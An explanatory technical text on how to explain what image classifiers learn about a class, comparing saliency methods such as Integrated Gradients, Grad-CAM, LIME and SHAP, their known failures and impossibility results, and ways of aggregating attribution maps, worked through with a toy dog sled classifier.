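# Explaining what a classifier has learned about a class: generative probing and instance-level attribution

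## Explaining a class and explaining a prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "hummingbird" or "dog sled". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. A developer can therefore measure how often the labels are right without knowing what in the pictures produces them. An explanation can address why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog sled", or what the network treats as evidence of a dog sled in general.

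High accuracy does not show what a classifier has learned about a class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers gathered real photographs that show bird feeders but no hummingbirds, and that four different networks label "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. The researchers picked the photographs because they produce the error, so the collection shows that the error happens, but not how often. Monitoring test accuracy would not have revealed the error, since feeders in the training data appear only with the birds.

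A spurious feature, like the feeder, tends to accompany the object but is not part of it. The bird's beak or plumage would be a core feature. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it is enough on its own to trigger the label.

### What a classifier computes

The network receives a picture as numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a greyscale image as a grid of values from 0 (black) to 255 (white); a colour image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue. The numbers pass through a sequence of layers made of simple units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. A unit's activation is the value it produces for a given picture, and the network's internal units are those between the input and the final layer.

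The final layer produces one number per class, the logit. In the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues examined, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last internal layer, plus a constant. ResNet-50, a widely used architecture, has 2,048 units in that layer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so classes have to share units. A unit that detects the object itself for one class may detect only background for another.

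The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, but the two can behave differently. If a two-class network gives logits of 2 for "hummingbird" and 0 for "bee", the probability of "hummingbird" is 0.88. If the bee logit falls to −3, that probability rises to 0.99, even though the hummingbird logit has not changed.

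Many explanation methods use the gradient of a class score. For each pixel in a given picture, the gradient gives how fast the score would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.

Other methods need new images, which they get from generative models. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to turn a random code into an image by competing with a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. A text-to-image model, now often a diffusion model, generates images guided by a written description.

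Generative probing means using a generative model to make or edit pictures, feeding them to the classifier, and learning about the classifier from its responses. "Probing" has the same sense in *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), where "classifier probing" means testing with generated inputs. Much of the interpretability literature instead uses the word for training a small classifier on a network's internal activations to find out what information they hold.

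### Instance-level and class-level explanation

An instance-level attribution assigns each part of one input a share of the responsibility for the classifier's score. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define it for images as an operator that takes a network, a picture and a class and returns a signed number for every location in the picture. A heatmap of these numbers is called a saliency map.

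A class-level explanation describes how the classifier treats a class in general. It may be a synthetic picture, a ranked list of features or a paragraph of text. *GLARE* (2026) describes a system for asking questions about classifiers in plain language. It builds on explanations that give each class a logical formula over objects, such as "snow and dogs".

"Local" and "global" are the most common names for the two levels, but Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, keep "global" for explanations of the whole model and call explanations of a category "semi-local". Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write of interpreting a class and explaining a decision. These labels matter less than how a global explanation is defined. Stefani and colleagues define it as an average, or some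 similar aggregate, of the local maps over the data. This assumes that general knowledge about a classifier is a summary of many particular explanations, but a picture synthesised to represent a class is not such a summary.

### Two visualisations from one gradient

In an early paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. They used the gradient of the class score to produce two visualisations, one explaining a class and the other explaining a single prediction.

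One explanation is a picture of the class. The researchers searched for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the logit of the chosen class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The search began with an image of zeros and followed the gradient uphill to a local maximum. The researchers then added the average training image to the result, because the network had been trained on images with that average subtracted. They maximised the logit rather than the probability because a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes, as the hummingbird and bee example illustrates.

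This was an early use of activation maximization, the search for an input that maximizes a class score or the activation of an internal unit. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had already applied the idea in 2009 to networks trained without labels. The researcher chooses the penalty on large pixel values, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists it among the hand-designed constraints that may introduce their own biases.

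For the other visualisation, Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of S at a single photograph, took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a map. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by turning the maps into bounding boxes for a localisation contest, although the network had been trained only on class labels. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method did learn from location labels. The maps evidently carry information about where objects are, but this test can't establish whether they show what the network relied on. If the network relied on the snow around a sled, a map that correctly highlighted the snow would have been counted as a mistake.

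For a linear classifier, the two visualisations show the same pattern, apart from the signs of the weights, which the saliency map discards. Suppose that S(I) = w·I + b, so that every pixel has a fixed weight. The gradient is then w for every photograph. The image that maximises w·I + b − λ‖I‖² satisfies w − 2λI = 0, so I = w/(2λ), which is w rescaled.

Even so, instance-level and class-level questions about a linear model are not always equivalent. For example, a heavily weighted pixel adds nothing to a photograph's score if its value in that photograph is zero. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved that, for a linear model, an efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of features that guarantees one particular decision. They also proved that finding the smallest set that guarantees the decision on every input is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm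 exists for it unless P = NP.

Because a deep network is not linear, the gradient at a photograph describes the class score only near that photograph, and another photograph of the same class may have a quite different gradient. The image that maximises the class score may be far from any photograph.

### Three questions about one class

A small classifier shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose it recognises dog sleds from three features, snow (s), dogs (h) and a sled (k), each either present (1) or absent (0), so that there are eight possible inputs. Its score is z = 4sh + k, and it predicts "dog sled" when z is at least 3. The product sh, which equals 1 only when snow and dogs are both present, makes the classifier nonlinear.

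| Rest of the picture | Score without a sled | Score with a sled | Decision either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither snow nor dogs | 0 | 1 | Not "dog sled" |
| Snow only | 0 | 1 | Not "dog sled" |
| Dogs only | 0 | 1 | Not "dog sled" |
| Snow and dogs | 4 | 5 | "Dog sled" |

Let the features vary continuously between 0 and 1 for a moment, so that the score has a gradient. In a picture with snow and dogs, the gradient is 4 for snow, 4 for dogs and 1 for the sled. In an empty picture it is 0, 0 and 1, because a little snow achieves nothing without dogs, and the reverse. One classifier thus yields a saliency map that snow and dogs dominate and another that marks the sled alone. A gradient search that set out from exactly the empty picture would add the sled and then stop, at z = 1, with a picture that the classifier still rejects. (A slight random nudge at the start would free it.)

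What has this classifier learned about dog sleds? The question can mean at least three things.

It can mean "Which input scores highest?" The answer is the picture with all three features, at z = 5, which shows a team of dogs pulling a sled through snow. Anyone who saw it might reasonably conclude that the classifier had learned the right thing.

It can also mean identifying the evidence the classifier uses on real images of the class, which depends on the images as well as on the classifier. In a photograph with snow, dogs and a sled, deleting the snow lowers the score by 4 points, deleting the dogs lowers it by 4, and deleting the sled lowers it by 1. These losses add up to 9, although the score is only 5, because snow and dogs contribute four points jointly and deleting either one removes all four. Attribution methods differ in how they divide such joint contributions. A photograph of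 a sled parked in the snow with no dogs in the frame scores 1, and that point comes entirely from the sled. The sled would therefore seem minor in a collection of race photographs but would seem to be the only evidence in a collection of photographs of parked sleds.

It can also mean asking which changes alter the decision. Removing the snow or the dogs always reverses a positive decision, because z drops from 5 to 1, or from 4 to 0. Adding or removing the sled, the only core feature in the example, never alters a decision, and snow and dogs together are enough to trigger "dog sled" without it. This answer depends on the threshold, too. If the classifier required a score of 5, the sled would become indispensable even though the formula for z would be the same. In a network with many classes, the scores of the rival classes act as the threshold.

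For classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, Bassan and colleagues define exact terms for this last kind of answer. A set of features is a local sufficient reason for a decision if holding those features at their present values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if that is true for every input. In the toy example, snow and dogs form a global sufficient reason. A feature is necessary to a decision if every sufficient reason for that decision contains it. Snow and dogs are both necessary whenever the answer is "dog sled". The sled is globally redundant because, for every input, any sufficient reason that includes it remains sufficient without it.

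They also prove that the smallest global sufficient reason can be derived from instance-level explanations. It is the smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every set whose alteration could flip the decision on some input. In the toy example, changing the snow alone can flip some decisions and changing the dogs alone can flip others, so the smallest global sufficient reason consists of exactly those two features. Instance-level explanations can therefore be combined into a class-level one if they identify what could flip the decision and cover every input, but saliency maps from a few hundred photographs do neither.

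The toy simplifies a real case. Carnemolla and colleagues looked at the "dog sled" class of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, and at the five internal units most active for that class. Annotators had marked all five as spurious, and none of them includes a sled. This is evidence about what influences the network most, but it does not show that a sled contributes nothing, since the other 2,043 units could contribute a term like the toy's k. The annotations also depend on how people interpreted heatmaps, which Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, blame for some errors in that dataset.

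Their own method searches for images that maximise a class score. For "padlock" it produced patterned wood with no padlock, which exposed a spurious feature. The same search would have hidden the spurious feature in the toy dog sled classifier, because the top-scoring picture happens to contain the sled as well.

A classifier with only eight possible inputs can be checked by listing them all in a table. There are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so nobody can check a real classifier this way. Every method therefore covers only a small region of the input space, such as the available photographs or the images a generator can make.

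## How saliency and activation maps work, and when they mislead

### Gradients at one picture and along a path

Most saliency methods start from the gradient of a class score, and several were designed to address the gradient's limitations. The toy dog sled classifier illustrates one limitation. It computes the score z = 4sh + k from snow (s), dogs (h) and a sled (k), with a threshold of 3. When all three are present, the gradient is 4, 4 and 1. These values are rates of change at one picture, and they can't be shares of the score because they add up to 9 while the score is 5.

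The gradient can also be zero where the evidence is strongest. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though x alone determines the output. Similarly, when a classifier already assigns a class a probability close to 1, the gradient of that probability can be close to zero because small changes to any pixel barely change it.

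Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over a series of pictures. The series runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the photograph x. For feature i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the class score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice a program sums the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line, which usually comes within 5% of the integral. The method has a property known as completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the photograph's score minus the baseline's.

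If the baseline for the toy classifier is the empty picture, then s, h and k all equal α at a fraction α of the way to the full picture. The gradient for snow there is 4α, which averages 2 over the whole line, so snow gets 2 points. Dogs also get 2 and the sled gets 1, for a total of 5. The four points that depend on snow and dogs together are split equally between them, but this split depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a picture of bare snow, the snow doesn't change along the line, so it gets no points and the dogs get all four.

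The classifier gives a photograph with snow and a sled but no dogs 1 point and rejects it. Dogs stay at 0 all along the line, so the gradient for snow stays at 0 too, and Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to snow, 0 to dogs and 1 to the sled. This map is correct, because the sled supplied the only point, but someone who saw only the map might conclude that the classifier recognises dog sleds by the sled, which is the one feature that never alters its decisions. A map shows how much each part of one input contributed to the score, but not what the class requires, which in this case includes dogs that are not in the picture.

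The plain gradient does better in one respect, because for the same picture it is 0 for snow, 4 for dogs and 1 for the sled, which shows that adding dogs would raise the score. But the features of a real photograph are pixels, so when the dogs are absent there are no dog pixels to highlight.

To justify averaging gradients along a straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues draw on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. It shows that a method must integrate gradients along a path, or average over several paths, to satisfy completeness and three other conditions: a feature that the function ignores gets no attribution, the attributions for a sum of functions equal the sum of the attributions for each function, and two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to features that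 play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies several other derivations of the same method, but points out that each fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network, and the interaction between snow and dogs is most of what there is to know about the toy classifier.

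### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a deeper layer of the network. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter, or channel, produces a coarse grid of activations that records where the filter responded. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its channels tend to respond to object parts and still retain information about location.

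The method first computes the gradient of the logit yᶜ for class c with respect to every cell of every activation map Aₖ. It then averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per channel, and adds up the maps using those weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j),  L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The ReLU discards cells whose total is negative, on the reasoning that they probably belong to other classes. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph.

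Suppose the toy classifier sits on top of a layer with one map each for snow, dogs and sleds, and that the activations in a map add up to 1 when the feature is present. With everything present, the channel weights are 4, 4 and 1, the same as the gradient. But the heatmap also depends on how widely each feature is spread. If the dogs fill one cell, that cell gets 4. If the snow spreads evenly over ten cells, each gets 0.4, and a sled in a single cell gets 1. The sled then looks brighter than any patch of snow, although the snow channel has four times the weight. In the picture without dogs, the snow channel has weight 0 and the dog map is empty, so only the sled lights up.

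Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as an advance in telling classes apart. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covered the cat and the map for "boxer" covered the dog. Two pixel-level gradient methods gave nearly identical maps for both labels.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Perturbation methods don't need access to the inside of the network. They remove parts of the input and record how the class score changes. The simplest is occlusion, which moves a patch across the photograph. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a grey patch of 29 by 29 pixels across photographs of 224 by 224, three pixels at a time, and took the fall in class probability at each position as the attribution there. For the toy classifier's full picture, occlusion gives the same losses of 4, 4 and 1 as before.

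LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around it. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into perhaps 50 patches that follow its contours, greys out random sets of them a thousand times, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. In the toy example, the full picture has only eight versions. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is 2s + 2h + k − 1, which predicts a score of 4 for the full picture instead of the true 5, because no linear model can reproduce a product. If versions close to the original count for more, the coefficients of snow and dogs move from 2 towards 4, so the explanation depends on how much weight the user gives those versions.

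*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score when features are added to the picture one at a time, in every possible order. If snow and dogs raise the score by four points only when both are present, whichever is added second contributes all four, so each averages two. If each pixel is a feature, a 100-by-100 photograph has 10,000 factorial orders, so practical versions sample them or treat groups of pixels as single features.

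The table gives the attributions for snow, dogs and sled, in that order.

| Method | All three present (score 5) | Snow and sled only (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, empty baseline | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Occlusion | 4, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| SHAP, absent features set to 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

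SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

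SHAP also requires a decision about what it means for a feature to be "absent". According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined the value of a set of features as the model's expected output given those features. Suppose that half of all pictures contain snow, dogs and a sled, and the other half contain none of them. The average score is then 2.5, and seeing any one of the features raises the expected score to 5. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 2.5-point difference, so each gets about 0.83 on average. The sled now ranks level with the snow. If a crowd of spectators always appeared with the other three, it would get a share too, even though the classifier ignores it. These numbers are a reasonable measure of how much each feature helps an observer predict the score, but a poor account of what the classifier computes.

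### The missing-pixel problem

No pixel value stands for "missing", so grey, black and blurred patches are still input to the network, and they rarely occur in its training data. Agarwal and Nguyen show a photograph of a freight car to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowers this to 0.391. Greying out scattered pieces of the background, as LIME does, lowers it to 0.003, even though the car is still visible. The larger drop may have occurred because the grey pieces made a picture unlike anything the network had learned to handle. This is at least as likely as the background mattering far more than the car.

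Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed to fill the gap with something plausible. If r is the removed region, they want the classifier's average output over all the ways that r might have looked, given the rest of the picture:

p(c | picture without r) = E[p(c | rest of picture, fill for r)].

FIDO makes a saliency map by removing pixels from an image and filling the holes with a generative model that has learned to complete images. Its strongest version uses a GAN. FIDO gives every pixel its own probability of removal, then repeatedly samples a set of pixels to remove, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The final probabilities form the saliency map. One photograph takes about a minute. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the GAN version placed less of its map outside the box around the object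 than versions that filled the holes with blur, noise or average colour.

The search can look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, or for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when the program replaces everything else. Chang and colleagues preferred the second goal, because a search for ways to destroy a prediction can succeed through an odd fill that happens to raise the score of any one of ImageNet's 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same GAN but chose the first goal. The GAN had not been trained to generate a scene around an isolated object, and when they kept only the bird from a photograph, it filled the background with bits of feather and beak. When they removed the bird instead, the GAN filled the gap with believable background.

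They also measured how well different fills remove an object. They replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and had a classifier label the results. The classifier had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still gave the right species for 26.4% of the pictures with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one, 8.9% with a generated fill and 4.4% with random noise. Blur and grey leave the bird's outline visible. The case for generated fills is that they erase the bird nearly as well as noise does and leave a picture that looks like a photograph.

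A plausible fill can hide a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose that dogs and sleds in the training photographs always appear in snow. A good generator, asked to fill in the ground beneath a dog team, will produce snow, so the toy classifier's score will not change. The map will then give the snow no credit, even though the score would fall by four points without it. In the spectators example, correlation had the opposite effect and gave credit to a feature that the classifier does not use.

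Infilling also combines the two families of methods. It produces an ordinary saliency map for one photograph, but it computes every value in the map from the classifier's response to images that a generative model has edited, which is generative probing.

### Maps of untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps reflect the network by erasing what networks had learned and looking for changes in the maps. The first test replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end. It did the same to smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. The second test used networks that had learned to reproduce randomly shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy, and so had not learned the real relation between pictures and labels.

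Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. It did badly because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM maps, had the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

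In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline persists because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. With a black baseline, even random gradients produce a speckled copy of the photograph, which would falsely reassure someone checking the map by eye.

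*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the failed methods by arguing that the result depends on the images. If an image contains one object against a plain background, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both follow that object. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test, highlighting the relevant object in the trained network but not in the untrained one. The original result therefore holds for the images that Adebayo and colleagues used, but is weaker as a general ranking of methods.

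The test is also easy to pass, since any map that depends on the weights in some way will pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of network and takes the large changes in its maps as a sign that they show what the model uses. The test can't establish that much, and Adebayo and colleagues offered it as a way to rule methods out.

### Maps for competing labels

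A method can depend on the network's weights and still give the same map for every class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested for this by making two maps of each photograph, one for the network's top-ranked label and one for its second-ranked label, and comparing the brightest 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the typical overlap was below one half. They tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on four convolutional networks, sampling 1,000 validation photographs for each network and keeping those it classified correctly.

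On ImageNet, half of the 20 combinations of method and network failed. Grad-CAM failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG and passed only on DenseNet, where every method passed. But when the researchers took the maps from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolution, a few steps away, four of the five methods failed. A typical class activates fewer than 20 channels in the convolution, compared with roughly 1,050 in the normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues suggest that the small, selective set keeps the classes apart.

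These results are consistent with the cat and dog example, where the two classes are different objects in different places. In a photograph of one bird, the network's second choice is often another kind of bird, and the head may be evidence for both. Faithful maps for the two classes should then both highlight the head. In the toy world, a rival class with the score 4sh should get almost the same map as "dog sled". High overlap is therefore not an error in itself, but it means that the map cannot explain why the network chose one label over the other, which is often what the user wants to know.

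Williamson and colleagues propose CASE, a method that tries to isolate that difference. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the average. CASE passed the test on all four networks. When the researchers blanked out the brightest 5% of pixels, ResNet's confidence fell by about the same amount for CASE (0.141) as for Grad-CAM (0.136). VGG's confidence fell by 0.132 for CASE, less than for two other methods (0.154 and 0.147). Williamson and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff, since the pixels that separate two classes need not be the ones that the network's confidence depends on most.

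### The effect of the last layer

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that attribution maps can change a great deal when only the network's final layer changes. They froze networks pre-trained in several ways and trained a new final layer on each to classify ImageNet. To score the maps, they arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class.

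One comparison used two final layers that give the same probabilities for every input. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The maps scored 65.7% on the grid with one final layer and 11.9% with the other.

This happens because softmax gives the same probabilities when the same amount is added to every logit, even if that amount differs from picture to picture. In the toy classifier, suppose the rival answer "not dog sled" has a constant logit of 3. If we add 5k to both logits, they become 4sh + 6k and 3 + 5k. The probabilities and decisions stay the same, but the gradient of the "dog sled" logit for the sled rises from 1 to 6, so the sled now outranks snow and dogs. Ordinary training with softmax doesn't favor either version. A gradient map of the difference between the two logits would be unaffected,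 because the added amount cancels.

Gairola and colleagues instead trained with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalizes a final layer that raises the logits of wrong classes. With this loss, the grid score for relevance propagation rose from 52% to 92% on DINO, a network pretrained without labels, and from 19% to 51% on CLIP, which learned from captioned images. Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved. Grad-CAM and the product of input and gradient improved consistently only on networks designed to be easier to explain.

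Defenders of attribution can fairly reply to the jump from 52% to 92% that a final layer trained differently is a different classifier, so a faithful map of it should look different. That argument does not apply to the two layers with identical probabilities. The study also supports a more practical defence, that developers who want better maps can train for them. Changing the loss moved accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in three vision transformers. But the grid score can't show whether the new maps are more faithful, because it counts any part of the sled's photograph as correct, including the snow around the sled.

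### An impossibility theorem

The failures described so far are specific to particular methods and networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a failure that applies to a whole class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It concerns using a feature's attribution to infer how the model behaves when that feature changes within some range around its present value, such as whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same.

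The theorem has conditions on the method, the baseline and the model. The method must be complete. It must also be linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The baseline must put some weight outside the range in question, as a black image normally does. And the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Under these conditions, every rule for deciding between two behaviours on the basis of the attribution satisfies

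specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two quantities are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly keeping the first hypothesis and correctly rejecting it. A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

A model with a single feature shows the idea behind the proof. Completeness requires the attribution to equal F(x) − F(x′). This fixes the difference between the model's outputs at x and x′ but not its slope at x, so one model can be increasing at x and another decreasing while both have the same attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any attribution value and any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart. They cite a practical case of misreading attributions, in which researchers analysing clinical trials took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

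A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and tried to infer from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance on almost every task. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was near chance, but the features were single pixels, and people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time.

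*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem, arguing that a linear summary shouldn't be expected to capture a highly nonlinear model. But the counterexamples in the theorem's proof are simple functions with a few straight pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that for one family of curves, of the form axⁿ − x, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* itself proves that attribution to individual features can fail for simple functions when features are correlated, and recommends attributing to groups of features instead. This works well for the toy classifier, where snow and dogs get 4 points as a group and the sled gets 1, so the 4 points need no arbitrary split. But the theorem still applies to grouped attributions, as Bilodeau and colleagues show by extending it to groups.

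*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) holds that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, which is a better defence of it. With one feature this is plainly right, because the attribution is exactly the model's score for the input minus its score for the baseline. That reading is compatible with the theorem, which rules out treating the same number as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed.

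*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together in the data. If snow and dogs always appear together, one network may learn to rely on the snow and another on the dogs, with equal accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each network will therefore change from one to the other. Such a ranking may describe a particular classifier well, but it can't be used to predict what another classifier trained on the same photographs will learn.

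Bilodeau and colleagues identify several cases in which a user can still learn how a model behaves. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour. If a change to the input is small enough, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, the user can skip attribution and query the model repeatedly with altered inputs, which works for any model whose output cannot change too abruptly. They estimate that if such a model is sensitive to a 5% change in ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries would detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

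## Building a class-level account from many attribution maps

A saliency map explains only one picture, but defenders of attribution reasonably reply that we can compute maps for thousands of pictures and summarise them. The summary reflects the photographs the classifier is given in practice, so common evidence counts for more than rare evidence. For the toy dog sled classifier, with its score of 4sh + k, maps of a thousand race photographs would establish that snow and dogs usually dominate, which no single map can do.

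Averaging attribution maps pixel by pixel loses most of the information in them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ships. The wheelhouse is the main evidence in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others, but the average of the maps highlights only the centre of the image. A better summary has to sort the evidence into kinds before averaging or counting it.

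### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues' spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts attribution maps by appearance. It computes a map for each picture by layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps in a graph and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A person then inspects the few resulting groups.

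The best-known finding concerns horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers compared a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier, with a neural network. Clustering the Fisher vector model's maps for "horse" produced four groups. The evidence was a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in the remaining two. The tag is a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers cut it out, the model no longer recognised the horse. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

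The researchers could already see the tag in individual maps, so here the clustering mainly saved work. It was more useful for the neural network's "aeroplane" class, where it revealed that the network used the padding around the photographs as evidence. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

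In both cases, the researchers formed a suspicion from the maps, then confirmed it by altering pictures and running the classifier again. Generative probing automates this confirmation step.

Clustering also compares maps location by location, which probably explains why the tag formed two groups, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that a watermark appearing in different corners of different images would be split across several clusters, so nobody would see a single cause.

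### Averaging over named regions

Hinns and Martens sort the evidence by what it depicts. A segmentation model outlines regions such as "eyes" or "mane" in each photograph, and a program computes the mean attribution of every region:

āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) Σ Mᵢ(x, y) A(x, y),

where A is the saliency map, Mᵢ is 1 inside region i and 0 outside it, and Zᵢ is the number of pixels in the region. The program takes the absolute value of this mean, ranks the regions within each picture, and combines the results from all pictures into a Segment Attribution Table. The formula adapts one that Pfau and colleagues used in 2019 to measure a single region chosen in advance, such as ink markings on photographs of skin lesions.

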